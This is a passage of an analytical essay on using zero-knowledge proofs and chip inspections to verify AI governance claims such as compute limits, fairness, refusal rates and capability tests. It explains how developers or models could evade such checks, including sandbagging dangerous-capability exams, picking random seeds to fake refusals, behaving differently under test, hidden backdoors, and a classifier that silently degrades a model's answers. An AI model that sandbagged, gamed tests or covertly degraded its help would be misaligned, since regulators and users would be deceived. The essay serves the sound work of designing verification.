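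Shavit proposes collecting evidence while the run is in progress. At the start, the developer commits to its settings and to the order of its training data. During the run, built-in software on the chips copies part of the weights at random moments and records a hash of each copy. To forge the record, the developer would need a false training history that produces those exact weights along the way, but when it commits, it does not know what the weights will be or when the chips will copy them. Shavit concedes that this method is hard to extend to online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data during the run, so there is no data order to commit to beforehand. This limitation has become more important as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning.

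### The run nobody declared

A commitment, however early, does not cover a training run that the developer keeps secret. Suppose a developer trains model A with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and proves that A stayed under the limit. It could send the regulator exactly the same proof whether or not it had also secretly trained model B with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the regulator cannot tell from the proof whether B exists, and better cryptography would not help. If B wrote the text on which A trained, A's low figure would be accurate but badly misleading.

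The regulator therefore needs evidence about chips. Shavit proposes a directory of who owns every AI chip, which looked feasible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make them. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner had not secretly sold it, look for signs of tampering, and read the hashes of the copied weights. The owner would have to explain each hash with a training record.

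A little probability shows why a small sample can be enough. Suppose a secret run occupies a fraction $q$ of a developer's chips, and each of those chips has a probability $u$ of holding a hash from the run. One random inspection exposes the run with probability $qu$, so $s$ inspections all miss it with probability

$$(1 - qu)^s.$$

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so $q$ is 0.04 for an owner of 100,000 chips. If each chip copies its weights every ten days on average and inspectors look at a month's worth of hashes, $u$ is $1 - e^{-3}$, or 0.95. About 60 inspections a year then give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3's, which is 400 times smaller, would take about 24,000 inspections for the same chance. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs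 of $10^{25}$ FLOP anywhere on Earth. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, and the work grows in proportion to the number of chips.

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a hash from the first half of such a run appears compliant. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Owners who use AI chips for unrelated work, such as climate models, would need exemptions until someone finds a reliable way to tell the two kinds of work apart.

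This design uses cryptography for the hashes, the chips' signatures and the commitments. Shavit would have the two sides repeat parts of the training on a computer cluster that both trust, rather than use zero-knowledge proofs, which he considered far too inefficient for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues now dispute that judgment.

Baker and colleagues place the undeclared run within a wider scheme that divides verification into four claims. A cheat will target whichever claim is checked worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for that claim. Zero-knowledge proofs are much more relevant to some of the four claims than to others.

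| Claim to verify | What a zero-knowledge proof can contribute | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came about as declared | A proof of training or inference on the committed records | Chip logs that tie the records to a real run |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | A proof of any property that a program can compute | Signed sources for facts about the data |
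| Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work | A confidential sum of the declared computing | Chip counts and power readings |
| No hidden data centres or chip collections exist | Nothing | Chip registries, inspections, informants |

Under the weakest-claim rule, even flawless proofs in the first two rows do not help a treaty if its parties cannot find each other's hidden data centres.

Outside evidence can turn the unprovable claim in the third row into a matter of arithmetic. Ten thousand H100s running at top speed for 30 days could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the owner proves that its declared work used $2 \times 10^{25}$ of that, too little remains for a secret run of $10^{25}$ that month, although two such months would be enough. The estimate is looser in practice because large training runs commonly reach less than half of a chip's top speed. An honest owner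 might account for only $10^{25}$ and leave $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ unexplained, which is enough for the secret run. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficient the declared work could have been, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

The proposal has six layers for gathering the outside evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, would cover all four claims on its own. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about the violation is willing to reveal it or lies badly. It will probably be possible to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Cryptography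 also plays a supporting role, since a chip signs its own logs with a key that its owner cannot read, and "Confidential Computing", a hardware feature, lets two parties pool encrypted data that only an agreed program can decrypt.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. One option is for a chip to prove its location by signing replies to servers around the world, since its distance from each server limits how fast a reply can arrive. However, anyone who extracts the chip's key can fake the location. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, enough that the groups can run models for users but cannot train a large model together.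 This restriction requires no access to anyone's code, and therefore no proof about that code.

They also use the phrase "zero-knowledge" for tamper-resistant processors that would monitor a chip and report only whether it complied with the rules, and for AI inspectors that both sides trust. These arrangements hide secrets as a zero-knowledge proof does, but their soundness depends on the device or the AI system. Most of the mechanisms they survey need years of development. Their fallback is physical access for inspectors, who could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and putting up cameras.

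### What the proof still adds

Defenders of zero-knowledge proofs can fairly reply that every audit depends on outside evidence, and that this doesn't make record-keeping useless. A financial auditor, for example, asks the bank to confirm a balance and counts the stock in the warehouse, because the company's books can't prove that the money and stock they list exist.

The reply is right, and commitments also make the outside checks more effective. An auditor could pick 300 of the million photographs at random, have the developer open those records, and telephone the people concerned. If one label in a hundred is false, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one false label. The developer committed to all the records beforehand, so it cannot change the 300 after learning which ones the auditor chose. The other 999,700 stay private. A false commitment also remains on file,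 so if an employee later leaks the real records, anyone can see that they do not match it.

Proofs also extend a small amount of trusted evidence to many objects, as the warhead protocol shows. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) gives an example in which inspectors compare 25 objects with one reference warhead and have a 96 percent chance of catching a state that slips in a single fake. The inspectors have to guard only the reference warhead all the way from the missile to the test hall. Similarly, once an auditor has thoroughly examined one committed model, proofs of inference can tie any number of later answers to it. An undeclared model has no commitment to compare with anything, so the effort that proofs save on declared models is best spent on counting chips.

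## Whether the proved statement answers the governance question

Suppose a lender has true and complete records and wants to prove that it complies with a law against discriminating between men and women. Someone first has to turn "does not discriminate" into a condition that a program can check. The law may offer little help, since Garg and colleagues point out that AI rules in several jurisdictions share demands, such as high-quality datasets, but leave the technical details open. The third premise is that a proof of the chosen condition answers the original question.

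Let 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and suppose that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those 100 people. It passes a test called equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates among the men and women who would repay, because both rates are 100 percent. Another common test, demographic parity, requires

$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{approved} \mid \text{man}] - \Pr[\text{approved} \mid \text{woman}]\bigr| \le \theta$$

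for an agreed threshold $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.1, the model fails, because the gap is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The lender could close the gap by approving 50 people from each group. It would then turn away at least ten men who would repay, and if it approved all 40 women who would, the first test would show 83 percent against 100. The lender could prove either result in zero knowledge, and both proofs would be sound. Cryptography can't tell anyone which test the law means, and a lender that is free to choose will choose the one it passes.

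### Proving a benchmark score

Companies publish test scores for models that nobody else may inspect. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the team built to back such scores with proofs. The software translates a model into arithmetic constraints for a proof system. The provider runs the model on every test item and makes a zkSNARK for each, which proves that a model whose weights have a certain fingerprint gave that output. Anyone can then compute the score from the outputs and proofs. A customer can later demand a proof for one of her own queries and compare its fingerprint with the one in the test proofs.

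The system took 46 minutes to produce each proof for a small language model with 250,000 weights and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking a proof took under three seconds. A language model needs one proof for every token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours to prove, or less if many machines shared the work. Proofs of inference now require far less computation.

A provider may not want to publish all its outputs, because a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. South and colleagues therefore describe an extra proof that adds up the score and reveals nothing else. This protects the provider but makes the certificate less informative. A single accuracy figure for a face-recognition system can hide that the system works much better on white men than on other people. Somebody with the full set of outputs could discover this, even if the test's designers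 hadn't thought of it.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that splits an audit into two stages. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights, taking the order of the data from a public source of random bits. An outsider can then propose any function of the data and weights, not just a test score, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it computed the function correctly. The paper acknowledges that ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated training data.

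Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested zero-knowledge audits on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving where a given film ranked among the others to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost 42 cents in computing. Narrowing this to one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Their most expensive audit, at $8,456, trained the recommender twice to measure how a change in the inputs affected its recommendations. They compare this with the $13 million that S&P 500 companies pay on average for a financial audit, but auditing a recommender for 3,706 films is a much smaller task than auditing a large company.

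The term "censorship audit" overstates what the ranking test can show. The test proves, for example, that a western ranks at the 20th percentile for a certain user. The provider may have suppressed the film, or the user may dislike westerns. To tell which, an auditor needs to know what rank the film should have had, and there is no committed record of that.

### Proofs of fairness

Researchers have built more specialised proofs for fairness than for most other properties, and the systems differ in how the test data are chosen. Confidential-PROFITT, an early system included in a survey by Allen and colleagues, lets a developer prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. But the developer chooses the training data, and a model that is fair on those data may treat real customers unfairly.

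*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate containing a distance $\epsilon$. If the customer's sex or race were different, and her other details changed by no more than $\epsilon$ in total, the model would still give her the same answer. This claim covers infinitely many hypothetical customers, so testing on examples could not establish it. It can be proved because a simple neural network divides its possible inputs into flat-sided regions and behaves like a linear formula in each one. The prover starts from the region that contains the customer and searches outward for the nearest boundary where the decision changes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so this approach suits only very small networks.

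Even with a correct certificate, the customer must work out whether her $\epsilon$ is large enough. The distance ignores only the characteristics that somebody has labelled as sensitive. If a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, two otherwise identical applicants from different neighbourhoods may be further apart than $\epsilon$, and the certificate would still be valid if the model treated them differently.

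*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures fairness between groups on the queries that customers send. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to her query, so the provider cannot substitute another. The auditor later checks a random sample of the answers, and the sample needs to grow very little as the number of customers rises. A provider cannot prepare for this test by studying a benchmark, but it can still influence who becomes a customer. If a lender's advertising discourages poorer women from applying, its approval rates for men and women may look equal.

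A later system, *FairZK* (2025), computes a bound on a model's unfairness from the model's weights and aggregate information about the inputs, without individual test cases. The developer therefore has no test set to study beforehand, and the proof is much faster than one that runs the model on many examples. But the bound may overstate the unfairness, so a fair model could still fail to get a good certificate.

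| System | What a proof shows | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The committed model gave this output on this test item | Language model, 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token |
| ZKAudit | An agreed function of the data and weights has this value | Image classifiers of up to about 3.5 million weights | $108 to check 1,020 images |
| FairProof | Small changes, including a change of sex or race, would not alter this customer's result | Neural network, 130 weights | 236 seconds per customer, as measured in the *OATH* paper |
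| OATH | Approval rates for two groups of real customers are close | Neural network, 42.5 million weights | 0.23 seconds per query, plus 9.7 seconds per query for the audit |
| FairZK | A bound on unfairness is below a threshold | Neural network, 47 million weights | 343 seconds per proof |

The resource figures come from different machines and cover different tasks, so only large differences between them mean much. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards.

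### Who chooses the test data and the randomness

A developer that sees the test before committing to a model can prepare the model for it, and many published designs allow this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. It showed that a provider could obtain a valid certificate of over 99 percent accuracy for a model that was right less than 30 percent of the time on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, and adding a proof of training would not have prevented the problem.

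Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws the test items at random, and only then does the provider make its proof. Because the model can no longer change, its score on the sample is evidence about its performance on the whole population from which the items came. Let $t$ be the error rate that the regulator tolerates and $\delta$ a safety margin. The auditor accepts the model if it gets at most a fraction $t + \delta$ of the $n$ items wrong. A model whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$ then passes with probability at most

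$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With a random sample of 10,000 items, the chance that the sample rate differs from the true rate by more than 2 percentage points is less than one in a thousand. If the regulator tolerates a true rate of 1 percent, the auditor accepts up to 3 percent on the sample and can be confident that the true rate is at most 5 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items and therefore roughly four times as much proving.

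The test items become less useful once the provider has seen them, because it can prepare its next model for them. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public dataset or reuses one whose contents the provider has largely learned. Regulators would therefore keep needing new test data, which can be hard to collect in fields such as medicine.

Another option is to hide the auditor's questions from the provider. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor looks up entries in a committed database by "private information retrieval", a technique that returns an entry without revealing to the database's owner which one. This could work for a model with a limited number of possible inputs, but not for a chatbot, because nobody could build a database of its answers to every prompt.

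The auditor should not have complete freedom either, especially if the provider is paying for the audit, because it could pick easy items. A better arrangement is for the auditor to commit to a large pool of items before it sees the provider's commitment. The two sides then draw from the pool using a random seed that both contribute to, so neither can steer the selection.

Chatbots need a second random seed, because they choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model complies with any given dangerous request half the time. If the developer may pick the seed, it can try 20 seeds for each request and prove only a run in which the model refused. The chance that the model complies in all 20 runs is about one in a million, so the model would almost certainly appear to refuse every request on a list of 1,000. As with Kroll and colleagues' visa lottery, the solution is to derive the randomness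 from a seed that the developer does not control.

### A refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts

A regulator may want to know whether people can get dangerous help from a chatbot. The developer could prove that its committed model refused at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests on a published list. Researchers are developing proofs of this kind for language models. Liang and colleagues include safety in the fixed catalogue of objectives for their outcome certificates.

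The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a refusal. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will accept an answer that opens with such a phrase and then gives the instructions. A second AI model could judge the answers instead, but the developer would have to commit to that model as well and prove that it produced each verdict, and it would still make mistakes. The statement also needs a condition on usefulness, since a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

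A published list lets the developer train the model to refuse those 1,000 requests and little else. Drawing fresh prompts after the developer has committed to a model would solve this problem and show how often the model refuses typical dangerous requests. But people who want dangerous help do not send typical requests. They try different wordings until one works, and then they can share it. If one prompt in a million gets past the model's training, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including any such prompt. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can also contain hidden behaviours that no efficient test will find.

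The certificate would still be useful to a regulator concerned with casual misuse, where average behaviour matters most. Guarding against determined attackers would require a proof that covers every possible prompt, and no practical proof of that kind exists for a large language model.

### A book that survives in paraphrase

Garg and colleagues list "copyright secured" among the guarantees that a proof about training data might provide. A developer can use a sorted list of fingerprints to prove that its dataset contains no exact copy of a given book. But changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, so a translation would pass the test, as would a copy with a different title page.

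A stricter rule could require the developer to fingerprint every run of 50 consecutive words, which would catch long passages copied word for word. But it would miss a detailed summary on a fan website, or a retelling by another AI model trained on the book. The developer's model might learn the plot and characters from such sources, and perhaps some of the style.

ZKAudit's copyright test is better designed than a test for exact matches. It extracts numerical features from each training item and proves that no item's features are too similar to those of the copyright holder's work. On a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs, this cost $108, or about ten cents per image. A similar test for text could catch many paraphrases, but at the same price per item, checking ten billion documents would cost about a billion dollars.

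Somebody would also have to choose the feature extractor and set the threshold for too much similarity. A strict threshold may count two unrelated detective stories as copies, while a loose one lets a careful paraphrase through. A court deciding whether one text copies another looks at what was taken and how much of it is original, and a distance between two lists of numbers can serve only as evidence on that question.

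ZKAudit can prove training that starts from a publicly available model, and its image experiments adapted an existing model to a new task in this way. A proof that a photograph is not among the 1,020 flower images therefore does not rule out that the photograph was in the original model's training data. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a proof that starts from random weights, but that proof would have to cover the entire original training run.

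An exclusion proof may also not address the copyright holder's concern. If she fears that the chatbot will recite her book, someone needs to test the model's outputs, and the proof is only indirectly relevant. If she wants payment for the use of her work, the proof is relevant because the history of the data matters even when the model never repeats a sentence.

### A capability that the model does not show

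Suppose next that a treaty bans models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer proves that its model scored 30 percent on a difficult virology exam, below the treaty's limit of 50 percent. The auditor wrote the questions and revealed them only after the developer had committed to the model, so the developer could not prepare for them.

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, and a high score is good evidence that the model has the ability being tested. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer wants a low score, which a model can get even if it has the ability. A developer could train its model to hold back on dangerous subjects, which AI researchers call "sandbagging". A low score can also be misleading for innocent reasons, for example if the model would have done much better with a search engine or more time to reason. The proof shows that the committed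 model gave these answers, but not that they were the best answers somebody could get from it.

The treaty could specify what the developer must do to bring out the model's abilities for the test. The proved statement might then be that the model scored below 50 percent even after the developer trained it on 5,000 worked examples chosen by the auditor and gave it a certain set of tools. The developer could still prove this, but would also need to produce a short proof of training. This requirement would make simple sandbagging much harder, and I think any serious capability certificate would need something like it. The certificate would still cover only the methods that the auditor specified. An adversary with stolen weights could train the model for longer or on better examples, and people keep finding new ways to improve a finished model's results.

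A model's exam answers also don't show whether it would help novices make weapons. To test that, researchers would have to give some novices the model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups did on a suitable laboratory task. The result depends on what people do in the laboratory, so no proof about the model's computations can establish it. The regulator would have to rely on the researchers' signed results.

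A certificate of this kind is more useful when the model fails the test by showing the capability. If it scores 80 percent, the regulator knows that the capability exists, even if the auditor overlooked some methods of eliciting it.

### A classifier around the model

The last example concerns a service that uses exactly the weights it claims to use. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Claude Fable, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026. By this account, Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that a classifier would check for people using Fable to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service did not allow. When the classifier detected such use, the system would make the answers worse without telling the user. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, however, the model should be open about any way in which it is not helping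 as well as it can. After public protests, Anthropic began sending these requests to another model, Opus 4.8, and showing the user when it did so.

Forethought worries that a company could do the same thing without disclosing it. A classifier could make an honest model less honest on certain subjects, or change the answers only for members of one political party. The company could switch such a rule on and off quickly, and few users would be able to notice.

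Whether a proof of inference would have revealed the hidden version of Fable's safeguard depends on how the system degraded the answers. The documentation mentioned several methods. One was to add a small set of extra weights, and another was to shift the model's intermediate values. Either would change the computation, so the provider could not prove that the output came from the committed model alone. A third method was to modify the prompt. Chatbot companies routinely put hidden instructions before the user's message, and a proof that keeps them secret would allow an extra line telling the model to do a poor job. The weights would still match the commitment, and the proof would be valid.

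In *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, South (2025) distinguishes an AI model from the AI system built around it, which includes components such as user interfaces and safety mechanisms. To rule out hidden changes, the provider would have to commit to the whole system: the classifier, the hidden instructions, and the rules that connect them to the model. A proof for each answer could then show that the same system served everybody.

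A committed system may still contain a rule that treats some people badly, and applying the rule consistently does not make it acceptable, so the regulator has to specify what the system may do. Some useful conditions are easy to prove because they concern only the small program that connects the parts. One example is that the user sees a notice whenever the classifier intervenes, a condition Anthropic's revised arrangement appears to meet. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that describe how the whole service behaves, and these could supply more conditions of this kind.

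Test scores would also have to cover the whole system. A school mathematics benchmark would never have triggered a classifier that detects AI research, so Fable's certified score would have been accurate for most users but wrong for the few affected by the rule.

### Fixed questions and auditors who explore

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it prompts and read the replies. With access to the weights, auditors can search for weaknesses much more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and see how its behaviour changes after further training. With access to documents and internal test results, they can work out where to look. If this argument is right, it is a serious objection to relying on zero-knowledge proofs, which settle only questions chosen in advance.

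Proofs can reproduce some of this work. ZKAudit accepts any function of the data and weights, so an auditor could submit an automated attack that uses the weights to search for a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. The developer would run the attack and prove whether it succeeded within, say, 500 steps. The auditor could then submit a different attack, but every round requires a new proof and the developer's cooperation, and "nothing found" gives the auditor little idea of what to try next. Somebody reading the model's replies might notice that it keeps mentioning that it is being tested, whereas a proof would reveal this only if the auditor had already suspected it and submitted a function to check for it.

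Defenders of proofs can reply that full access doesn't remove most of the problems described above. Auditors who hold the weights cannot try every prompt either. They still have to choose between demographic parity and equality of opportunity, and full access doesn't make a low score on a virology exam easier to interpret if the developer has trained the model to underperform. Franzese and colleagues, who describe fairness proofs as a kind of full access "for a set of pre-specified operations", add that even auditors with real access struggle to detect manipulated data and swapped models. If Anthropic had given an auditor only Fable's weights, she would not have found the classifier, because it was outside the model.

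*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points out that any audit needs a standard to compare with. It cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only while the test ran. The regulators had the actual cars and were still deceived, because the company knew what the test looked like. A proof that the test equipment had worked correctly would not have helped.

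The same case also supports Casper and colleagues. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring the cars' exhaust emissions on ordinary roads, which the official test did not require. The defenders are therefore right that it is difficult to choose a measure and to test every input, but their reply does not make up for the loss of open-ended investigation.

Regulators could combine full-access audits with zero-knowledge proofs. Auditors would examine one version of a model, look for problems nobody had anticipated, and turn their findings into precise tests. The developer would then prove the results of those tests for each later version, without giving outsiders access to the weights again. The auditors would have to return from time to time, because a new version may have new problems. Companies already give outside testers some access, so this is realistic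 within one country. It would be much harder between rival states, because each would first have to let the other's inspectors handle its weights.

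## Why proving a neural network costs more than running it

A developer that proves test results for each new version of its model has to pay for the proofs, so this use depends on the fourth premise, that proofs are affordable. In measurements that Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, making a proof took about 90 to 11,000 times as long as the ordinary computation on the same machine. Following a network through the steps of a proof shows why.

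### From a network to equations

Each layer of a language model takes a table of numbers with one row per token, multiplies it by tables of weights, and passes the results through functions that are not simple sums and products. A proof system needs these steps written as equations over a finite field, which here is the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by a prime $p$. Fields are useful because two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. If $p$ is in the billions, a verifier who compares two low-degree polynomials at one random point will almost always notice a difference.

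Weights are fractions, so the developer picks a unit, say a hundredth, and stores 0.37 as 37. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result in ten-thousandths, so the program must divide by 100 and round to get back to hundredths. Division in a field does not round. Among the remainders modulo 11, for example, 7 divided by 2 is 9, because $2 \times 9 = 18$ leaves remainder 7. The prover therefore supplies the rounded answer and proves that it is right. To divide 1,234 by 100 and round down, it supplies the quotient 12 and the remainder 34, and proves that $1234 = 100 \times 12 + 34$ and that 34 lies between 0 and 99.

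### Checking a matrix product by random projection

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Let $A$ hold the numbers for two tokens and $B$ the weights of a tiny layer:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A verifier who receives $C$ can check it without multiplying $A$ by $B$. The verifier picks a random vector, such as $r = (1, 2)$, and computes $Br = (17, 23)$ and then $A(Br) = (63, 143)$. The verifier also computes $Cr$ and accepts because it is also $(63, 143)$. With matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes 69 billion.

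The prover must commit to $C$ before it learns $r$. Otherwise it could change the first row of $C$ from $(19, 22)$ to $(21, 21)$, and the check would still pass because $21 + 2 \times 21 = 63$. When the entries of $r$ are random elements of the field, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. This check is Freivalds' algorithm.

The trouble is that the verifier has to read all three matrices, including the secret weights.

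### Sumcheck

Sumcheck is the protocol that counts bad prompts by replacing one variable at a time with a random number. Here it lets the verifier read only one number from each matrix. Checking a claim of the form $\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} g(x) = c$ takes $n$ rounds, one for each variable. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), if $g$ has degree at most $d$ in each variable, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field.

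In the example, the verifier first asks about a random blend of the rows and columns of $C$. Suppose it gives the two rows the weights $-1$ and $2$, and the two columns the weights $-2$ and $3$. Each pair of weights is random except that it must add up to 1. With these weights, blending the rows of $A$ gives $(5, 6)$, blending the columns of $B$ gives $(8, 10)$, and blending both the rows and columns of $C$ gives 100. The claim to prove is now $5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10 = 100$.

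The prover sends the polynomial

$$g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t^2,$$

which equals the first product at $t = 0$ and the second at $t = 1$. The verifier confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$ and picks a random $t$, say 4. The polynomial gives $g(4) = 144$. For this to be right, $A$ must contribute $5 + 4 = 9$ and $B$ must contribute $8 + 8 = 16$, and the prover opens its commitments to show that they do. A prover who had claimed 104 would have had to send a different polynomial, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random $t$ would almost certainly expose it.

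A sum of two terms takes one round, and a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve. With a prime of about two billion, the error bound for twelve rounds is roughly one in 89 million. That is too high for a proof without back-and-forth, because the prover derives the verifier's questions by hashing and can keep varying its messages until it gets a question that lets a false proof pass. Solberg therefore draws the random numbers from an extended field of about $2^{124}$ elements, each made of four elements of the original field.

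To prove a whole network, the prover works back from the output to the prompt, using a series of sumchecks to turn claims about each layer into claims about the layer before it. For a model with 32 billion weights and an input of 4,096 tokens, Solberg's proof uses about 506,000 random challenges. Sumcheck alone does not give zero knowledge, because the prover computes the sumcheck polynomials from the weights. A zero-knowledge version has to mask those polynomials with random numbers.

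Proving a large matrix product this way adds little work. After computing the product, the prover passes over the matrix entries a few times. For square matrices of width $m$, this takes about $m^2$ steps, compared with $m^3$ for the multiplication itself. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a model's running time, but it is one of the easier operations to prove relative to its size.

### Lookup tables for everything else

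A language model decides how much attention each token pays to earlier ones with a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ into proportions:

$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}.$$

Building an exponential from sums and products takes many operations, so the prover and verifier agree on a public table that lists the rounded answer for every allowed input. The prover then shows that each input-output pair it used is a row in the table. The same method checks that a remainder such as 34 lies between 0 and 99.

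A common technique, LogUp, first squeezes each row into one number with a random multiplier. Suppose the table then contains 1, 2 and 3, and the model looked up 2, 2 and 3. The prover shows that

$$\frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-3} = \frac{2}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-3}$$

at a random value of $Z$. The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry used, with the number of uses on top. If the model had used 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain $1/(Z-7)$ and nothing on the right could match it.

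The remainders create a loophole here, much as they did with the three data centres. A prover who used the false value 7 exactly $p$ times would add $p/(Z-7)$ to the left side. Since $p$ counts as zero, the check would miss it. A small program makes far fewer than $p$ lookups, but Solberg's proof for an input of 16,384 tokens makes 720 billion, and his prime is about 2.1 billion. He closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into 726 groups, each with fewer than $p$ lookups.

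Larger tables are more precise but can take longer to prove. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, tested tables of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Shrinking two of its tables from 65,536 entries to 256 left the proving time at slightly over 100 seconds, because the number of lookups stayed the same. Enlarging them to 16.8 million entries raised the proving time to 266 seconds.

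Some functions still need a large table. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, the inputs to one normalisation step ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the entries in a 65,536-entry table were almost a full unit apart, and two thirds of the actual inputs rounded to zero. Using tables of that size throughout made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 1,500 times as high as with exact functions. Yoon and colleagues fixed this by enlarging only the tables for the main normalisation steps.

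### Commitments to weights and intermediate values

The sumcheck example ended with the prover showing that committed matrices contribute 9 and 16. Commitments that allow this are built in two main ways. One computes the fingerprint as a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve, which is similar to the commitments made from remainders but larger. The other uses hashing. The prover first lengthens the data with an error-correcting code, so that changing one number changes much of the encoded list. The prover then hashes the list in pieces and hashes the results in pairs until only a short fingerprint is left. When the verifier asks for a few random positions (153 in Solberg's system), a prover who has tampered with the data is very unlikely to have a consistent answer for all of them.

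Xia and colleagues tried both kinds on the same block of a transformer, the standard design for language models. With hashing, the proof was about seven times as large, but it took a third less time to produce and about 60 percent less time to check. The two versions also used different fields, which may account for some of the difference.

Answers to the verifier's spot checks can also leak data. Solberg's system is sound but not zero-knowledge, and each proof reveals a few more pieces of the encoded weights. He calculates that anyone with about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model. As built, the system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

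### Where the extra work comes from

AI chips are fast because they contain circuits that multiply many 8-bit or 16-bit values at once. Proofs based on elliptic curves use field elements of about 256 bits. To multiply two of these by the schoolbook method, a chip that handles 32 bits at a time needs 64 small multiplications, and then it must find the remainder. Newer proof systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, but until recently, proving software for graphics processors (GPUs) still ran almost entirely on their general integer circuits and left the circuits built for AI idle.

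The witness is also far larger than the model. When a model runs normally, the chip can discard most intermediate numbers once the next layer has used them, but a proof must account for every one, along with every lookup. Training adds the gradients, which are used to adjust each weight. In an example from Xia and colleagues, low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Proving one such step for a model with seven billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the model in 16-bit numbers.

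Longer inputs add to the prover's work. For a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg's system commits to 83 billion intermediate values at 4,096 tokens and 603 billion at 16,384. The number grows faster than the input because attention compares each token with all earlier ones.

The prover then has to commit to all these values, either by encoding and hashing them or by working them into a sum of elliptic curve points. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to about 268 million numbers (only about 1.1 gigabytes of raw data) and prove one claim about them.

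No GPU can hold terabytes of witness, so provers save memory by recomputing some values instead of storing them. Solberg's software stores only the numbers passed between layers and recomputes everything inside a layer each time it needs it, three times per proof in all. With this method, an input of 16,384 tokens needs 72 gibibytes of GPU memory, but one of about 32,000 tokens does not fit on a 96-gigabyte card.

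### Why most provers use an integer model

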